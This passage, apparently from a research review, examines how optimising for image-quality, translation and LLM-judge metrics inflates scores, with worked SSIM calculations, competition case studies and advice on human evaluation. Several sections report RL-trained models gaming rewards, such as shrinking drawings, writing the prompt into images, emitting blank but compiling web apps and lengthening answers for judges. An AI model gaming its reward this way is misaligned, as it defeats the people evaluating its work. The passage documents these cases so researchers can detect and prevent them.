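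Translations chosen using BLEURT also got inflated COMET scores, though less so, so switching to another learned metric didn't solve the problem. The researchers attribute the inflation to the strong correlation between the two metrics. Learned translation metrics often share training data and network designs, much as LPIPS and DISTS do.

Interference was milder when researchers used a metric to select training data instead of final translations. Pombal's team trained small models on 80,000 sentence pairs, selected from 10 million using one of three metrics. Each model scored best on the metric used to select its data, but most metrics, including BLEU, rated all three models above one trained on random pairs. The improvement was probably real, although the scores weren't enough to determine which selection method was best.

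The proposed remedy, MintAdjust, estimates the score the interfering metric would have given without interference. It learns to predict that metric's scores from several other metrics, using translations from unaffected systems, then applies the prediction to the affected system. On a majority of language pairs, the corrected scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than existing metrics did. Because the method relies on the other metrics, it can't correct an error they all share.

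### Missing text on a white page

Models that generate web pages, charts or vector drawings write code, which other software renders as an image. Developers can compare this image with a target and use the similarity as a reward. The renderer usually doesn't provide gradients, so developers train the model with reinforcement learning, often GRPO.

SSIM is a risky reward for this task. Take a white page on which 5 per cent of the SSIM windows contain black text, and assume the letters cover a fifth of each of those windows. The mean in such a window is 204 and the variance is 10,404. If the model leaves the window white, the luminance term is still 0.976, but the combined contrast and structure term is 58.52/(10,404 + 58.52), or 0.006. The window scores about 0.005, while every white window scores 1. The averages for whole pages are:

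| Page the model produces | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 1.00 |
| One paragraph in five missing | 0.99 |
| Completely blank | 0.95 |
| All the text, but moved to a blank part of the page | 0.90 |

Leaving out all the text lowers the score by only 0.05, because SSIM averages over windows that are mostly white. Moving the text lowers it twice as much, because the images then differ both where the text should be and where it now is. A model that can't place text exactly therefore scores better if it leaves the text out, just as a network that couldn't recover a texture scored better with a smooth patch. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of attempts, so even a difference of 0.05 can strongly influence training.

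*Chart2SVG* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes SSIM in a reward for turning pictures of charts into editable vector code. The visual part of the reward is the average of SSIM, PSNR and foreground overlap. Foreground overlap is the non-background area that both images share, divided by the non-background area that either covers, so a blank chart gets 0. The full reward also favours code that runs, and it penalises excessive length to stop the model from drawing the same shapes repeatedly.

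For evaluation, Cui and colleagues crop each chart to its content, because a prediction can match a plain background without reproducing the chart. If the content fills a tenth of the example page, half the windows in the crop contain text, so a blank result scores about 0.50 instead of 0.95. They also fail any output that is more than 97 per cent background.

On chart types not used in training, the paper's larger model scored 0.702 on SSIM, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.629. On LPIPS, which wasn't part of the reward, they were almost level, at 0.563 and 0.567. The larger lead on SSIM may partly result from training on it, though the models differ in many other ways.

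Other developers give SSIM a small role or none. *1D-Bench* (2026), a test of web-page code, gives SSIM a weight of 0.1 within the image score, which is half of the total, so SSIM determines 5 per cent of the result. *ScreenCoder* (2025) rewards matching blocks, similar text and correct positions, so missing text directly lowers the reward.

### When an SSIM-type reward worked

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Table2LaTeX-RL*, trained a model to turn pictures of tables into LaTeX, a typesetting language. For one reward, they split the original and rendered images into coarse and fine detail, calculate SSIM for each part and average the results. They call this CW-SSIM, although it is simpler than the usual metric of that name. The other reward compares the arrangement of the cells. Each reward is 1 if its score passes a threshold (0.6 for CW-SSIM and 0.9 for structure) and 0 otherwise.

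| Training for complex tables | CW-SSIM | Structure | Structure and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.581 | 0.905 | 0.848 |
| Structure reward only | 0.593 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| CW-SSIM reward only | 0.606 | 0.913 | 0.861 |
| Both rewards | 0.615 | 0.922 | 0.867 |

Training on CW-SSIM alone also improved both measures of the code, although neither was part of the reward. In a comparison on 200 tables, people voted for the model trained on both rewards 149 times and for the version before reinforcement learning 113 times. The researchers report no exploit.

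The training tables probably helped because they were large and complex, so they left less empty space than a typical web page. It probably also helped that the model was already good at writing tables before this training. The threshold also limits gaming, because raising CW-SSIM from 0.7 to 0.9 earns no extra reward.

### Exploits in the code and in the picture

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, rewarded a model for matching pixels, edges and DreamSim features, and for writing short code. They used SSIM only for evaluation. They describe three exploits:

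| What the model did | Why the reward rose | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Set the drawing's size to almost nothing | The software shrank the target to match, which removed nearly all its detail | Always draw at the target's size |
| Wrote ever shorter code until the drawings failed | The length reward was highest at half the original's length | Give length a small weight at first and raise it gradually |
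| Wrote the prompt as text inside the picture | CLIP matched the written words with the prompt | Remove such text before scoring and add a vision–language judge |

None of these exploits depends on SSIM. With the tiny drawing, the model changed how the software prepared the images for comparison, so even a perfect similarity metric would have failed. The length reward favoured shorter code whether or not the drawing improved. Code as long as the original scored 0.75, and code half that length scored the full 1.

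To reduce the influence of large plain areas, Rodriguez and colleagues rescale both images to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before measuring squared error. Their pixel reward then equals 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between the two images. A perfect copy gets 1 and an unrelated drawing gets −1. If the software leaves a blank image's pixels at zero after rescaling, the image gets 0, which is higher than the pixel reward for any drawing with a correlation below 0.5. The edge and DreamSim rewards may make up for this.

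Their 7-billion-parameter model's SSIM rose from 0.794 to 0.892 on drawings from the same source as the training data. On icons, which it hadn't trained on, SSIM fell from 0.883 to 0.816, while a similarity score based on the image network DINO rose from 85 to 90 out of 100. The researchers attribute the fall to thin lines being slightly misplaced on white backgrounds, the same problem as with the moved text. Their explanation is plausible, but no viewers checked whether the icons had improved.

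Checking the code alone can also fail badly. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a model rewarded for code that passed a compiler and a style checker. About 74 per cent of its web apps compiled, but they displayed blank pages, and part of the code was a string of meaningless words. This failure disappeared when a language model was added to read the code and judge whether it did the task.

*WebVibe* (2026) gives no reward unless the page runs and displays content. Half of the remaining reward comes from tests of links and controls, and half from visual similarity judged by a model. *ReLook* (2025) also gives zero without a valid screenshot, and multiplies its judge's visual score by a factor that penalises long answers. *RefineSVG* (2026) added a reward for efficient code because its model accumulated redundant shapes.

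### Similarity scores that miss small errors

Learned image features can miss important differences between charts. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a chart with a DINO similarity above 0.99 to its target, even though the colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis are all wrong. DINO's training makes it tolerate small shifts, which helps with recognising objects but not with reading values from a chart.

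They replaced this score with a model that compares the two images and lists each error with its location and severity. The reward falls as the total severity rises. On a chart-writing benchmark, training on DINO similarity raised the average score from 69.6 to 76.1, and training on the error list raised it to 78.0. The DINO reward therefore helped on charts, although the researchers describe the gains from the older rewards as illusory. On tables, the older rewards made the model worse.

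Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found a clearer failure in *UI2Code^N*, where training on CLIP similarity made web pages worse on two benchmarks than before reinforcement learning. Using a vision–language judge to score each page helped somewhat. Having the judge compare pages in pairs and basing each page's reward on its wins worked best, raising accuracy on one benchmark from 79.3 to 88.6 per cent.

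A vision–language judge also measured those results, so metric interference could have inflated the gain. Other evidence suggests at least part of it was real. Measures of block layout, text and position, which weren't in the reward, each rose by about 2 points. In a study of edits to existing pages, people's average rating rose from 4.60 to 4.87 out of 5. Fixing every element at exact coordinates, a shortcut that can look right but makes a page hard to adapt, also became slightly rarer.

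### Length, style and self-preference in judges

Developers often use a language model to judge written answers, either by scoring them or by choosing between two. The model has no original to compare an answer with, so its biases about presentation can affect the result.

Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both text and images and found them more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that suits one may not suit another. It also reports style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction. Style bias can penalise a model that uses fewer headings and lists, even if its answers are just as good.

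The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* gave their own outputs higher scores on average. This could be self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own answers, but it could also happen if those outputs were better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that these explanations are hard to separate. If a judge chooses its own answers 70 per cent of the time and people choose them 65 per cent, most of the preference is justified.

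*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an output as written by the judge or by another model biases verdicts in both directions. Hiding the author's name may not be enough to remove bias, because judges can also favour particular model families, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias and separates them from ordinary mistakes by starting with verdicts the judge got right. People can also manipulate judges deliberately.

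### Optimising for a judge's score

A small bias can have a large effect when someone selects or trains on the score. Suppose a judge scores each answer by adding its quality to half its length, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and length is unrelated to quality. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will be 2.24 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.12 above it in length. If answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, its expected length is about 412 words.

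Training can exploit such a bias more thoroughly than selection can. A random error in the judge's score for one answer does little to help the model on the next question, but a preference for length applies to every question. The model can also keep lengthening an answer that is already correct and complete, and therefore hard to improve.

Pombal and colleagues found that selecting translations by a judge's score inflates that score, just as selecting by COMET inflates COMET. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose among Chinese-to-English translations, its average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF fell from 49.8 to 47.0. A second judge, InstructScore, rated these choices slightly above the baseline, so its ratings did not reveal the problem.

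Rodriguez and colleagues trained a text-only model to write drawings from descriptions, using a vision–language judge as part of the reward. A larger judge from the same family then rated how well the drawings matched everyday scene descriptions, and the average rating rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. CLIP similarity also rose, from 22.5 to 24.4, and the published drawings fit their prompts better. But the two judges may share biases, so the rating could overstate the improvement.

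The closest evidence for conversational answers is still the over-optimisation curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, but it doesn't show how soon quality would fall with a particular judge.

### What carries over from SSIM

COMET lowers its score too little for errors in numbers, much as SSIM does for errors in bright areas. Neither fault is obvious from the metric's average correlation with human ratings.

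The size of an error is a much poorer guide to its importance in text than in pictures. A single wrong digit can make a sentence false, whereas a change of one grey level rarely matters in a photograph. Charts and web pages have the same problem as text, since a slightly misplaced point can misrepresent the data while the picture looks almost the same.

SSIM's guarantee that only the reference gets a perfect score is also less useful for text. A sentence has many good translations, and BLEU penalises all those that differ from the reference. COMET gives more of them high scores, but for the same reason it can also give a high score to a translation with a wrong name.

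Some errors in text and code are easier to check directly than errors in a photograph. A program can compare the numbers in a translation with those in the source, look for missing words on a web page or click its buttons. These checks can reveal errors that barely change a similarity score, but they don't measure overall quality, and a model can learn to satisfy them too, as happened with the blank web apps.

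## How to score outputs that may have been optimised for the score

Developers have no automatic check for the overall quality of a picture comparable to checking the digits in a translation, so they still rely on metrics, even for systems that may have been optimised to score well on them. How much a score can show depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

### What a score can support

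The least demanding use of SSIM is checking for regressions, meaning losses of quality after a software change. If an update lowers an encoder's SSIM on the same videos at the same bitrate, the output has changed and is worth inspecting. This works even for an encoder tuned to SSIM, since the tuning affects both versions. An unchanged score doesn't rule out damage, though, because the versions may differ in colour or something else SSIM doesn't measure.

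Ranking systems that never used the metric requires evidence that it predicts ratings for the kind of damage those systems produce. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of restoration systems: networks trained for pixel accuracy, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. PSNR and SSIM were highest for the first generation, although its pictures were badly over-smoothed. LPIPS scores were better for the second generation than for the third, while the researchers found the third clearly better by eye. A metric can therefore rank systems of different kinds wrongly even if none of them trained on it.

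Inferring quality from a score is even harder, partly because an SSIM of, say, 0.95 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of perceived quality. Venkataramanan and colleagues used a collection of videos to fit a curve that predicts ratings from SSIM. When they applied it to the LIVE photographs, its typical error was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a curve fitted to those photographs.

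### Why optimisation weakens the evidence

A score is evidence of quality if good outputs are more likely to reach it than poor ones. Suppose 80 per cent of real improvements to a system raise SSIM by 0.01, but only 10 per cent of changes invisible to viewers do. If both kinds are equally common, a change that raises SSIM by that much has an 89 per cent chance of being a real improvement.

The argument also depends on two premises. The first is that some poor outputs score well, which earlier examples established for SSIM, VMAF and LPIPS. The second is that optimisation makes such outputs more common. Training on a metric nearly always raises it, as Ding and colleagues found with the networks they trained. If, after such training, 99 per cent of real improvements and 95 per cent of the other outputs reach the same gain in SSIM, the chance that an output with that gain is a real improvement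 falls from 89 to 51 per cent.

This last premise holds better for some kinds of optimisation than for others. Picking the highest-scoring of a hundred pictures from a fixed pool doesn't change how good a picture with a given score is likely to be. But selection distorts comparisons between systems, because a system that tries a hundred versions will usually outscore an equally good system that tries only one. Training a model to raise the score can do more harm, because it produces new kinds of picture for which the old relation between score and quality may not hold.

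A metric would be safe to optimise if it ranked every picture the optimiser could produce as people do, because a higher score would then always mean a better picture. But it is hard to know when a metric is that good. Fingscheidt and colleagues note that VMAF NEG had the highest correlation with human ratings on JPEG AI, a compression standard based on neural networks. Yet training a decoder on NEG alone visibly damaged its pictures. The correlation was measured on images that nobody had optimised for NEG, so it couldn't rule out such damage.

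Whether a metric is safe to use also depends on the optimiser. It may be safe for choosing among three encoder settings but unsafe for training a decoder with millions of weights. Evidence that a metric is safe with a particular optimiser therefore has to include human ratings of that optimiser's outputs, and once those outputs have been rated, the metric is no longer needed to judge them.

### Disclosure and held-out metrics

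The easiest check is to list every metric that influenced the system, including those used outside the training loss. There are examples in reports from NTIRE, an annual workshop that runs image restoration competitions. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one team that used PSNR to choose how to blend two networks, and another that used it to decide which stage of training to keep. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Short-form UGC Video Restoration in the Wild* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that used no-reference quality models to select 500,000 training videos from 3 million.

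If a team discloses which metrics influenced its model, readers know which scores to discount, but not by how much. The team can't disclose influences it doesn't know about, such as a metric someone else used to select a pretrained network. Metrics can also influence a model through a public leaderboard. Entrants in the super-resolution competition could upload results and immediately see eight scores, so any of the eight could guide their choices without being part of a loss function.

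A held-out metric provides independent evidence only if it fails in different ways from the optimised one. Metric interference in translation showed that two related learned metrics can rise together, and image metrics have similar family ties:

| Optimised metric | Weak check | What they share | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | MS-SSIM | Contrast and structure terms | LPIPS or DISTS |
| LPIPS | DISTS | Features from a recognition network | PSNR and SSIM |
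| VMAF | VMAF NEG | VIF and the detail measure | PSNR and a colour metric |
| HPS | PickScore | CLIP | A judge that looks for visible flaws |

*Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) introduces to this field a statistical test of whether one metric's correlation with ratings is significantly higher than another's. The test can help with choosing between candidate metrics.

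Even a well-chosen held-out metric can't detect an error that both it and the optimised metric ignore. It can also raise a false alarm, as when PSNR falls because a system has replaced blur with convincing texture. Once a team uses the held-out metric to choose between versions, it is no longer an independent check.

### Finding where the gain comes from

Comparing the gain on the trained metric with the gain on others requires a common unit, and for codecs bitrate works well. Suppose training raises SSIM as much as 15 per cent more bits would, but improves PSNR and LPIPS only as much as 3 per cent more bits would. About four-fifths of the SSIM gain then doesn't show up on the other metrics. That part may be gaming or a real improvement that the other metrics don't detect, so viewers should compare output from before and after the training. This check would not catch a gain that comes from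 a weakness shared by all three metrics.

*LIC-Audit* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case among learned codecs trained on MSE. Most of the gaps between these codecs narrowed when the researchers measured quality with MS-SSIM instead of PSNR, which is a function of MSE.

Averages can also hide serious failures, so it helps to look at the lowest-scoring regions and pictures as well as the mean. Results may differ by subject matter. In a viewing study by Yu and colleagues, people rated SUPIR, a diffusion system, at least as good as HAT, an older system, in 83.5 per cent of comparisons overall. For hand-drawn pictures, they rated HAT at least as good 77.7 per cent of the time.

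Inspecting the low-scoring regions of an SSIM map reveals local damage, but not errors that SSIM barely penalises. It is also useful to inspect regions where two unrelated metrics disagree. The search for equal-scoring pairs described earlier can find errors that these checks miss, though failing to find a bad pair is weak evidence that none exists.

### Reporting SSIM

Two teams can report different SSIM values for identical pictures. The examples below follow from the standard formula:

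| Pictures compared | Setting and score | Other setting and score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey, and the same with noise of variance 100 | Full size: 0.37 | Shrunk by a factor of 4: 0.90 |
| Black and white, with pixel values stored from 0 to 1 | Data range of 1: 0.0001 | Data range of 255: 0.87 |
| Red of value 255 and green of value 130 | Older greyscale weights: 1.00 | Newer greyscale weights: 0.87 |
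| Noise of variance 100, five pixels from an edge between grey 50 and grey 200 | Gaussian window: 0.51 | Rectangular window: 0.97 |

The data range is L in the formula. If the software is set for values up to 255 but receives values up to 1, the constants C₁ and C₂ dominate the result, and even opposite pictures score well. That mismatch is a mistake, whereas the other rows show legitimate choices. The older greyscale weights were given earlier, and the newer ones are 0.213 for red, 0.715 for green and 0.072 for blue. Both windows in the last row are 11 by 11 pixels, but the rectangular one gives distant pixels full weight, so the edge hides more of the noise.

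Common software differs on several of these settings. According to Venkataramanan and colleagues, FFmpeg uses 8 by 8 rectangular windows on the full-size picture, while Netflix's libvmaf uses Gaussian windows and shrinks large pictures first. One common shrinking rule divides the height by 256 and rounds up, so it shrinks a picture 510 pixels high by a factor of two and one 520 pixels high by a factor of three. The NTIRE super-resolution competition excludes a 4-pixel border and scores only the brightness channel.

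A useful SSIM report includes the software and its version, colour conversion, data range, window, downsampling, border treatment and the method used to average the scores. Running one program on every system's outputs is safer than copying scores from other papers, though it can't show whether a system was trained on SSIM.

Such details can reverse published rankings. Fu and colleagues re-ran eight public codec releases and found that none stated all its measurement rules. In one comparison on a standard image set, the released results showed the codec GLIC needing 1.00 per cent fewer bits than HPCM for the same PSNR, but under common rules it needed 1.43 per cent more. For another pair of codecs, changing only the image padding reversed the result. Fu's team also warns that, without results for individual images, differences below about 2.15 per cent on the 24 Kodak photographs are too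 small to support a claim.

### Comparing pictures with people

A claim that one system's pictures look better needs evidence from viewers who don't know which system made each picture. Yu and colleagues found that only 5 of 26 well-known restoration papers from 2014 to 2025 included a user study, while 25 reported PSNR.

Most studies show two versions in random order and ask people to choose. Ding and colleagues let viewers zoom in and take as long as they liked, and included five pairs with an obvious answer to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. *Good, Cheap, and Fast* (2024) checked attention by replacing one compressed picture with the original in 10 per cent of comparisons. For *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026), a testing company screened viewers for colour blindness, contrast sensitivity and the ability to notice compression damage. Screening reduces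 noise but makes the panel more observant than the general public. The same study showed pictures at double size by default, which makes small flaws easier to see.

The number of choices needed depends on the size of the preference. Suppose people would pick system B 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

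n = [(1.96·√0.25 + 0.84·√(0.6·0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

This formula assumes that the choices are independent. Ten people who compare versions of the same photograph will tend to agree, because some photographs suit one system better. If the correlation between their choices is 0.2, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many choices. This is about 543 choices, or ten people for each of 55 photographs. Adding photographs therefore helps more than adding people per photograph. Detecting a preference of 55 per cent would take about four times as many choices.

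Published studies vary widely in size. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) collected at least 10 responses for each pair of videos and let people call the two equal. *VLIC* (2025) collected between 1,812 and 15,705 choices for each of three image sets and converted them into Elo ratings. Elo ratings change after every comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. *VLIC* therefore averaged the ratings over 10,000 random orders. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by fitting all the comparisons at once.

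Human comparisons can miss errors that viewers can't check, such as a wrong digit on a number plate when the original isn't shown. A team can also optimise for human comparisons by repeatedly adjusting its system to please the same panel on the same photographs. In that case, the final test needs new people and new photographs.

### An invented example

Suppose two systems enlarge small photographs. System A trained on SSIM. System B trained on mean absolute error together with a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real photographs. Neither team used LPIPS for training, tuning or selection. Ten people compared the outputs for each of 40 photographs, first without the original and then beside it. All the figures here are invented:

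| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.171 |
| Chosen as better-looking | 38% | 62% |
| Chosen as closer to the original | 53% | 47% |

The SSIM figures show that system A's training worked, but not that its pictures are better than system B's, because A was trained on SSIM and SSIM penalises any texture B adds that isn't in the reference image.

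Neither system was optimised for LPIPS, so B's lead on it is some evidence that B reproduces texture better. But leftover noise can improve an LPIPS score just as real texture does, so the researchers should inspect smooth areas such as sky before relying on this result.

If choices about the same photograph again have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 choices carry about as much information as 143 independent ones, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 8 points. The preference for B's appearance is larger than that, so the researchers can say that people like these viewers prefer B on photographs like these. The result for closeness to the original is within the margin, so they can't say which system is more faithful, or that the two are equally faithful.

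Suppose the researchers look at the worst regions and find that B changed the letters on shop signs in three photographs. B is still a reasonable choice for a family photo album, but an archive that needs readable signs shouldn't use it, even though most viewers prefer its pictures.

### How competitions combine metrics and people

Competition organisers have to expect optimisation, because entrants know the scoring rule in advance. Some rely on metrics alone. The perceptual track of the 2026 NTIRE super-resolution competition uses this formula:

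score = (1 − LPIPS) + (1 − DISTS) + CLIP-IQA + MANIQA + MUSIQ/100 + max(0, (10 − NIQE)/10)

*The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) ranks entries by a combination of six metrics and their speed on a phone processor. Four of the metrics need no reference image. The fairness rules forbid training on the test originals, but they don't forbid training on the metrics.

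Some competitions rely mainly on human ratings. In Microsoft's *ICME 2025 Grand Challenge on Video Super-Resolution for Video Conferencing*, viewers compared each processed clip with the source and rated it from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The primary track of the NTIRE video competition was a user study in which people judged fidelity, visual quality and steadiness over time. A separate track used PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, MUSIQ and a measure of flicker.

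The same team won both video tracks, but the teams that viewers placed second to eighth came in nearly the reverse order on the metrics, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Teams could submit different videos to each track, so this doesn't prove that the metrics were wrong. At least one team, the viewers' second choice, added an extra model for the metric track. Requiring the same videos for both tracks would make the two rankings a better test of the metrics.

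*NTIRE 2025 the 2nd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) in the Wild* (Liang, Timofte and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that combines metric scores with human judgement. Teams reached the final on a score calculated from PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS and NIQE. Twenty students and engineers then picked the best three results for each of 50 new photographs, without knowing which team had made each one. The final ranking gave the metric score a weight of 0.4 and the final round 0.6, and also considered efficiency.

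In the track for low-light photographs, the team with the highest metric score got no points from viewers. It still finished fourth of seven, ahead of a team with 25 points from viewers, because the metric score counted towards the final ranking. The metric and viewer rankings correlated at −0.64 in this track and −0.36 in the other, which had 12 finalists. With so few teams, either correlation could be due to chance. The metric scores and viewer points also came from different photographs, and the teams with the lowest metric scores had already been eliminated.

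Competition rules can also make it harder to enter many versions of a method and benefit from the luckiest score. *Questions Regarding Submission Rules* (gorgeous, 2025), a forum post about the Challenge on Learned Image Compression, quotes a rule that disqualifies small variations of one method submitted by the same or overlapping teams.

### Do metric ensembles resist optimisation?

Combining metrics helps if their errors differ. In the earlier best-of-100 example, half of the winner's expected score came from error. Averaging six metrics with independent errors would reduce that share to 14 per cent. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the share would be 37 per cent, and averaging an unlimited number of such metrics would only reduce it to 33 per cent.

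A model can be trained on every metric in an ensemble. The winner of the perceptual track in the NTIRE super-resolution challenge trained on all six metrics in the scoring formula, replacing NIQE with an approximation that worked better with gradient descent. The runner-up trained on five. A team that trained on none came 23rd of 31 and gave this as one reason for its low rank.

The third-placed team provides the most direct evidence of gaming. It added a CLIP-based loss to raise its CLIP-IQA score, and reported that this improved the no-reference metrics but could add false textures. The team wrote that textures looked more natural and visual quality was better without that loss. This is the team's judgement, but it had no obvious reason to criticise its own entry.

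Equal weights also didn't give the metrics equal influence. CLIP-IQA scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.97 across the teams, while DISTS scores varied by only 0.12. One team came ninth with the second-worst LPIPS and DISTS scores of the 31 teams, just ahead of a team with the second-best LPIPS score. The winner led the runner-up by 0.0187, and 0.0175 of that came from CLIP-IQA, which both teams had used in training. No viewers rated these pictures, so it isn't clear which of the leading teams deserved to win.

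Training on an ensemble of metrics can prevent extreme failures. When Fingscheidt and colleagues added small shares of MSE and MS-SSIM to VMAF NEG, the decoder's PSNR no longer collapsed. But an ensemble used in training can't be independent evidence that the result looks good. Organisers could keep some metrics secret until the final round, which would stop entrants from training on them directly. Entrants could still benefit from weaknesses that the secret metrics share with the public ones, so people would still need to compare the leading entries blind.
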